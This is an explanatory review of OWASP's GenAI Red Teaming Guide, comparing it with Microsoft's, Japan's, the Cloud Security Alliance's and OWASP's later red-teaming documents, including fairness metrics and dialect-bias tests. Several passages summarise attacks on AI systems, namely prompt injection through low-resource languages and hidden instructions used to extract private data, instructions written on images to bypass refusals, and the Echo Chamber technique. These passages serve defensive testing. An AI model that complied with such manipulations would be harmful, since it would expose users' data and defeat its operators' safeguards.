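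Those models are now old, but newer ones show similar patterns. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three newer models rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. Tweets in African American English got worse ratings, and the gap generally grew when the models saw both versions of a tweet together, although the increase was less consistent in some other Llama models. A team testing software that ranks job applicants should test it on groups of applicants, because testing one applicant at a time might understate the bias.

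Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, extended the method to housing and to Nigerian varieties of English. All ten open-weight models they tested associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than Standard American English. Nigerian Standard English did better than the American standard in tenant screening but worse as the relationship became more personal. A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, although two native speakers checked them. The study measured probabilities inside the models, which testers often can't see from an application's replies, so similar replies to two dialects don't rule out this kind of bias.

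In the Guide's other, simpler example, a red team asked a car maker's Japanese chatbot about the legal alcohol limit for drivers, in both Japanese and English. When asked in English, the chatbot answered from the laws of English-speaking countries, which could badly mislead a visitor driving in Japan. OWASP admits the case is "slightly off-topic from bias", but it is useful because testers can check the answer against the law.

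### The fairness metrics

Appendix A also has four fairness metrics for systems that make decisions about people. Suppose a screening tool approves 60 of 100 applicants from the majority and 45 of 100 from a protected group. The statistical parity difference is the gap between the approval rates, 0.45 − 0.60 = −0.15. Disparate impact is their ratio, 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75. Equal approval rates would give a difference of 0 and a ratio of 1. The Guide doesn't specify which rate to subtract from which, so testers should state their choice. They should also report the uncertainty. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.29 to −0.01.

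The Guide misdefines the next metric, equal opportunity difference. It describes the metric as requiring that "the same proportion of each population receives the favorable outcome", which is statistical parity again. The standard definition compares true positive rates, meaning the share of qualified people in each group whom the tool approves.

The two definitions can give different verdicts on the same tool. Suppose that 60 of the majority applicants are qualified but only 30 of the protected group are, and that the approvals break down like this:

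| | Majority | Protected group |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants approved | 48 of 60 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Unqualified applicants approved | 12 of 40 (30%) | 21 of 70 (30%) |
| All applicants approved | 60 of 100 (60%) | 45 of 100 (45%) |

The equal opportunity difference is −0.15 by the Guide's wording but zero by the standard definition. The average absolute odds difference, the last of the four metrics, is also zero, because it averages the gaps in true positive and false positive rates, both of which are zero here. These zeros don't prove that the tool is fair, since the records of who is qualified may reflect past discrimination. But a team that follows the Guide's wording will calculate statistical parity twice and won't measure separately how the tool treats qualified people.

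### What automated tools can judge

Tests on this scale need automation. OWASP recommends tools for running many attacks quickly, for repeating a fixed set of prompts to compare models or detect changes, and for finding patterns in the results. It is more cautious about using the tools to judge whether an attack worked, because their ability to do so "varies widely" and people still need to check for wrong labels. Passing most of a tool's tests doesn't prove that a model is secure, and failing most of them may only mean that the tool's developers designed them for a different type of model.

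*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) supports this caution. It compared automated judges on 100 harmful behaviours and found that agreement among them was not a reliable sign of accuracy. A team therefore still needs people to label a sample and can't just add judges and trust the majority. The choice of judge also affected Larsen's results. For Llama 3.1, one judge gave inconsistent verdicts on 32% of the requests and another on 27%.

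The Guide's table of tools dates from January 2025 and doesn't include release dates. At least one entry, NVIDIA's garak, was still in use in late 2026. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026), a tutorial Red Hat published in September, recommends it for a first scan of a model. Some of the other tools aren't suitable for testing a chatbot. CleverHans and Foolbox test machine-learning models against inputs subtly altered to cause errors, and Gymnasium is a library for developing reinforcement learning algorithms. Before adopting any tool in the table, including Microsoft's PyRIT, which the Guide calls excellent, a team should check when the tool was last updated.

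### Severity, reporting and monitoring

Once testers have confirmed a fault, they need to rank it. OWASP expects organisations to set their own severity levels but offers four as a general guide:

- Critical: an immediate safety or security risk that needs immediate attention.
- High: a significant ethical or operational impact that needs a rapid response.
- Medium: a notable concern that needs a planned fix.
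- Low: a minor issue to track and consider later.

The scale doesn't include how often a fault occurs. A chatbot that reveals a medical record once in 300 attempts has a more serious fault than one that gives every third user an irrelevant answer, but it would rank lower by success rate alone. A report therefore needs both the severity and the rate. The Guide asks for the test case, evidence, impact and recommended fix for each finding. Testers should add the number of successful attempts and the model's settings, such as its temperature.

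Even careful testing before launch will miss some rare faults. A fault that occurs in 0.1% of conversations would probably not appear in 500 trials, but it would appear about ten times a day in a service with 10,000 daily conversations. Test prompts may also differ from what users write. Kaur compared 9,089 real queries with AdvBench and another benchmark and found little similarity, although real attacks might resemble the benchmarks more closely. OWASP recommends repeating assessments weekly or more often, because models, uses and attacks all change.

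The red team's job is to test the monitoring system, though not, as the Guide acknowledges, to build it. If a simulated prompt injection doesn't trigger an alert, the red team should report the missing alert as a finding. The Guide's warning signs include long sessions, heavy token use and inconsistent answers to similar questions. It also cautions that logs of users' prompts may contain sensitive information, so operators need to restrict access to them.

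OWASP suggests alerts for prompts in "low-resource languages", for which models have little training data. Attackers sometimes translate harmful requests into these languages because safety filters often work less well in them. The alerts could create bias, since many of the people who set them off will just be writing in their own language. A team that uses them should measure false alarms separately for each language.

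## How the Guide compares with other guidance and what followed it

The Guide draws much of its advice on what to test from three NIST documents, which it calls the "ultimate references" on the scope of red-teaming: the AI Risk Management Framework, a profile applying the framework to generative AI, and a set of secure development practices. It places red-teaming under "Map 5.1", the part of the framework in which an organisation estimates how likely and how large a system's effects are, so a red team's findings are one input to a wider decision about risk.

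The generative AI profile asks testers to consider where a risk comes from and whether it lies in the model, the infrastructure or the wider ecosystem. It also says that the quality of the results depends on the team's background. The Guide quotes this passage and recommends consulting ordinary users, subject experts and members of affected groups as well as security specialists.

For threat modelling, the Guide also recommends MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems, and STRIDE, an older method for finding threats to software. It warns that STRIDE misses many of the social harms NIST covers, such as bias and child abuse material. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) gives teams some help in tracing their findings across all these documents. It matches 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks, including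 NIST's and ATLAS.

### Five companies without names

The Guide's chapter on best practices opens with profiles of five "influential AI organizations", labelled A to E:

- A has run a formal programme since 2018 and uses an automated framework to test models and applications with thousands of prompts.
- B uses threat intelligence to design multi-stage attacks and works alongside conventional security teams.
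- C recruits outside experts, generates attacks with AI and publishes "system cards" about its models' safety.
- D tests text, images and video, invites the public to take part and links the results to decisions about deployment.
- E measures eight cybersecurity risks with its own open-source framework.

Some of the companies behind the anonymized profiles are easy to guess. Microsoft founded its AI red team in 2018, and OpenAI publishes system cards and has a "Preparedness Framework", a name that appears in C's profile. The Guide's reference list includes documents from Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, but doesn't connect any of them to a profile.

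The profiles are much less useful without the names. A's profile describes its automation as "transformative", but a reader can't look up what changed, how many faults the team found before and after, or whether the claim came from the company's own publicity. All five profiles are favourable, and none describes a failed exercise. They're a reasonable source of ideas for organising a team, but they don't show that any of the methods work.

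### Microsoft's red team

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, dated 13 January 2025, shortly before the Guide's release, is Microsoft's account of its own work. By October 2024, its red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. The paper includes five case studies but no count of the faults the team found, and no outsider checked what the team missed.

Microsoft describes each test with five elements: the system, the actor, the attack methods, the weakness and the impact. The actor may be a scammer or an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident. This is a neater way to handle the Guide's example of a developer who asks for help and gets insecure code, because it doesn't require treating the model as an adversary. The developer is the actor, the model's tendency to write insecure code is the weakness, and the exposed application is the impact.

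The case studies support the Guide's advice to test the whole system. In one operation, testers used prompt injections in a low-resource language to discover a system's internal functions, then hid instructions in outside content to make the system write a script that ran those functions. They ran the script to extract private user data. In another, the system used an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a video-processing program, and an attacker could have used a crafted video file to access internal resources. The Guide similarly warns that AI red-teaming has "limited value" in an organisation without sound software security.

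Microsoft also found that a model that usually refused typed requests for illegal content often complied when testers wrote the instructions on an image. This supports the Guide's advice to try the same prompt in every kind of input the model accepts.

The two documents differ more on where to begin. The Guide's blueprint starts with the model, although its strategy chapter first ranks applications by business impact. Microsoft starts with the harm a particular product could cause and works backwards to possible attacks. It also rules out attacks that require abilities the model lacks. For example, a small model that can't decode Base64, a way of encoding text, won't follow instructions written in it, so testing that attack is probably a waste of time.

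The Guide and Microsoft's team also differ on how much testers need to know about the model's internals. The Guide suggests investigating the network's number of layers and dimensions to make attacks more precise. Microsoft's team found that simple handwritten prompts often worked as well as, or better than, attacks calculated from a model's gradients, which most commercial systems don't expose. For a company renting a model on a limited budget, Microsoft's advice is more useful.

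The Guide combines benchmarking and red teaming in one exercise, but one of Microsoft's eight lessons is that "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking". Microsoft's partner teams run the standard benchmarks, while its red team looks for harms that are specific to a product or too new for any benchmark to cover. The red team does test for bias, however. It gave a text-to-image model prompts such as "a secretary" and "a boss", ran each one 50 times, and labelled the gender of the people in the pictures by hand. Fifty images can expose a strong stereotype but not a slight one. If a model draws a boss as a woman half the time, a sample of that size could easily show anything from 36% to 64% women.

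### Japan's guide

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (version 1.10, March 2025) is mainly for managers who develop or provide AI systems and the executives responsible for them. It has 15 steps in three processes: preparation, attack, and reporting with plans for improvement. It is clearer than OWASP's Guide about who does what. The system's managers supply information and fix the faults, but the person planning the attacks must be independent of them.

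Its most useful steps turn a general risk into a test. For each risk, testers ask whether malicious input can get past the checks in front of the model, whether the model then produces something harmful, and whether that output gets past the checks behind it. For example, if an application runs code that its model writes, testers would check whether a malicious request reaches the model, whether the model writes a dangerous command, and whether the application executes it. OWASP's Guide covers the same points in separate checklists, so a team has to connect them itself.

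The Japanese guide also explains how to combine automated scans with expert work. The scans try many known attacks on individual prompts. Experts then check the apparent successes, because many are false positives, and use the real ones to build attacks on the whole system. Like OWASP, the Japan AI Safety Institute wants teams to set success criteria and repeat attacks. It adds an explicit warning that real attackers may still succeed even if every attack in an exercise fails.

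To prepare version 1.10 of its red-teaming guide, the Japan AI Safety Institute red-teamed a system that uses retrieval-augmented generation and published examples of the resulting documents in Japanese. This shows that a team can carry out the procedure, but not that the procedure finds more faults than other methods. The institute has since built an open-source evaluation environment, released in September 2025, that puts the red-teaming guide and a companion guide into practice (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026).

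The two guides test fairness differently. The Japanese guide defines red-teaming as testing from an attacker's point of view, and its fairness example checks whether a model resists prompts intended to elicit unfair answers. OWASP's dialect tests don't require an attacker. A lender's chatbot could refuse every request for a racist remark and still give worse advice to people who write in a particular dialect, so passing the Japanese test wouldn't rule out the fault OWASP tests for.

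### Guides to agents and numbered tests

The Cloud Security Alliance wrote its *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) with the OWASP AI Exchange. It is for security professionals, agent developers and penetration testers, according to OODA Loop's *Agentic AI Red Teaming*, and gives step-by-step procedures and logging advice for each of twelve threat categories. In one example, an agent told to monitor breakthroughs in quantum computing searches databases, stores what it finds and sends alerts, and testers examine each action separately.

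The twelve categories closely match the twelve agent tasks in OWASP's Guide, but the two lists aren't independent. The Guide cites an unfinished document called *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* for its tasks, and the alliance's publication is almost certainly the finished version. Three of the AI Exchange leaders credited by the Cloud Security Alliance (2025), Behnaz Karimi, Yuvaraj Govindarajulu and Rajiv Bahl, also contributed to OWASP's Guide. The alliance's version is the better starting point for a team testing an agent, since it has the procedures that the Guide's short appendix lacks.

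OWASP also has a separate AI Testing Guide, which reached version 1.0 in November 2025, according to Srivastava, in *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*. It sorts its tests into application, model, infrastructure and data categories. It also numbers each test, so AITG-APP-01 covers prompt injection and AITG-APP-02 covers indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions arrive through a document or web page. The numbers make it easier for a team to report exactly which tests it ran and to repeat them after a fix. The categories don't match the red-teaming Guide's phases, since they include a separate one for data but none for the human and business failures in the runtime phase.

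| Document | Main purpose | What it tests | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI Red Teaming Guide, from OWASP | Introduce the subject and list what to test | Model, implementation, system and live use | Contributors' experience, cited research and anonymous company profiles |
| *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* | Share one team's experience | Mostly complete products, but also models | More than 80 operations at Microsoft |
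| Methodology guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute | Help managers plan and run an exercise | The whole system, after trials of individual prompts | Existing guidance and a trial on one kind of system |
| Agent guide from the Cloud Security Alliance | Give procedures for attacking agents | Agents and the systems they control | Earlier threat frameworks |
| AI Testing Guide, from OWASP | Provide a library of numbered tests | Application, model, infrastructure and data | OWASP's lists of threats, mapped to parts of a system |

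A team could use several of these together. The Japanese guide is the best for organising an exercise, and the numbered tests are a better starting point than the Guide's one-line entries. The Guide is still useful for checking whether the plan has left out a type of harm or a part of the system.

### What OWASP published next

The Guide describes itself as the start of a series that would later cover practical procedures and detailed scenarios. Later OWASP material includes criteria to help buyers evaluate vendors of red-teaming services and automated tools. The criteria distinguish simple systems, such as chatbots, from more advanced ones. This distinction matters because a product that only sends prompts to a chatbot may be of little use for testing an agent that can spend money.

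A survey of the AI and agent red-teaming market followed for the second quarter of 2026. In September, OWASP announced an expanded online directory of security products that includes a red-teaming section. Both are better places to find current products than the Guide's table from January 2025. In the same announcement, OWASP welcomed new sponsors, including WitnessAI, which sells AI security software. Buyers should therefore treat the directory as a list of candidates and choose between them using the criteria and a trial on their own system.

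### The Manual

OWASP published the *GenAI Red Teaming Manual* on 20 October 2026, after a period of public comment. The most detailed description of its method comes from NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to it and wrote about the draft on 1 July. The Manual's appendix also features the company's own attack technique, Echo Chamber, which leads a model to build on its earlier answers until its safety measures weaken. NeuralTrust therefore has an interest in praising the Manual, though its description of the phases matches OWASP's summary. The eight phases are:

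1. Planning: the team agrees on objectives, skills and rules for the exercise.
2. Reconnaissance: testers gather information about the target, for instance by working out which family of models it uses from the way it refuses requests.
3. Attack surface mapping: they chart every point where someone could influence the system and match known threats to each.
4. Exploitation: they carry out attacks, including prompt injection, poisoned documents and instructions hidden in images or audio.
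5. Persistence: they check whether the effects outlast a single conversation and whether an attacker could gain further powers.
6. Impact assessment: they establish what data the attack exposed, how far the damage could spread and how severe it is.
7. Reporting: they score the results in a way others can reproduce and explain them to executives, engineers and compliance staff.
8. Remediation: the team turns each confirmed attack into a repeatable test and a means of detecting similar attacks.

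The Manual divides the work by stage of an engagement, while the Guide divides it by layer. For the shopping assistant in the Guide's phishing example, a tester following the Guide would look for separate faults in the model, the review data, the web page and the support desk, while one following the Manual would plan one attack, plant the link and trace it through all of them. In the persistence phase, the tester would also check whether the link survives in a saved summary after the shop deletes the review, which is easy to miss when working layer by layer.

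Working by stage suits attacks that combine several small weaknesses, as in Microsoft's operation with the internal functions. It also gives testers an order to work in, which the Guide's checklists don't. But a team could follow one successful attack to the end and never examine half the system. The Guide's layers help prevent this, and they make it easier to decide who should fix each fault. Teams can get both advantages by running the exercise in the Manual's order and recording which of the Guide's layers each attack tested.

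The draft went further than the Guide on scoring. NeuralTrust lists attack success rate, recall, false positive rate and pass@k among its metrics. Recall, the share of real cases that a detector catches, corresponds to the Guide's detection rate. Pass@k usually means the chance of at least one success in k attempts. Because it includes the number of attempts in the result, it would prevent some of the misleading comparisons between attack success rates.

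Bias fits less easily into the eight phases, because a model can treat two dialects unequally without an intruder, and there is nothing to exploit or escalate. OWASP describes the Manual as covering "security, safety, and robustness". Neither that short summary nor NeuralTrust's account mentions bias, though the Manual itself may cover it. OWASP's other pages are inconsistent. *AI Red Teaming* leaves bias out of its list of five things that red teams test, which range from prompt injection to attacks that spread between agents, but the initiative's own page, *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation*, still includes bias in its aims. A team responsible for fairness should keep using the Guide's dialect tests, with the standard definitions of the fairness metrics, whichever document it follows for security.

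The initiative's page lists the Manual and the older Guide together and doesn't say that one replaces the other. Since the Guide had promised practical procedures, the Manual is best understood as a supplement to it. For a security exercise, though, most testers will probably want to start with the Manual.

### Use and evidence

Companies have based their own advice on the Guide. Promptfoo, whose chief executive contributed to the Guide, published a getting-started guide, Sauter's *OWASP Red Teaming*. Resilient Cyber's *Implementing GenAI Red Teaming* presented the Guide's recommendations to a newsletter audience of more than 30,000. Both publications are evidence that people in the industry find the Guide useful or commercially convenient, but neither measures whether teams that follow it find more faults.

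A fair test of the Guide wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could plant known faults in several applications, give comparable teams the same time and tools, and give only some teams the Guide. They would then count the planted faults each team found and its false alarms. They could test the Manual and the Japanese guide the same way. Until someone reports such results, the case for any of these documents rests mainly on expert judgement.

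The Guide's measures of success include the number and severity of vulnerabilities found, but a team may find more because its target is less secure. OWASP partly recognises this and says the "real measure" is whether the exercise tested the intended uses and attacks. That better measures whether the team did what it planned, but a team could still score well with a badly chosen plan.

### Criticism from researchers

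Much of the academic criticism concerns red-teaming in general. In 2024, Feffer and Sinha described exercises that differed in their purpose, what they tested and the decisions that followed. The Guide partly addresses this by including a step where teams state their objectives, exclusions and success criteria before they start. The Manual's emphasis on reproducible results should also help. But the Guide's advice under "Transparency and Reporting" covers communication with development teams, not customers or the public. A company can follow it fully and publish nothing, so Feffer and Sinha's worry about security theatre remains largely unaddressed.

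*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* criticized the field in 2025 for focusing on flaws in individual models and neglecting the people and systems around them. This criticism applies less to the Guide, because three of its four phases go beyond the model. The Guide is weaker on a problem described in *Organization Matters*, that developers and clients can limit what a red team tests. It recommends external audits, but an outside firm may face the same limits if the client sets its scope. The Japanese guide addresses the problem more directly by requiring attack planners to be independent.

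Microsoft's team raises a more basic difficulty. It cites theoretical and experimental work showing that if a language model has any chance of producing a given output, a long enough prompt can elicit it, so no amount of red-teaming can prove such a model safe. It therefore aims to make attacks require more effort through repeated rounds of testing and fixing, as Microsoft did with its Phi-3 models. A team following the Guide could adopt this aim by recording how many attempts and hours of skilled work a successful attack took before and after each fix.
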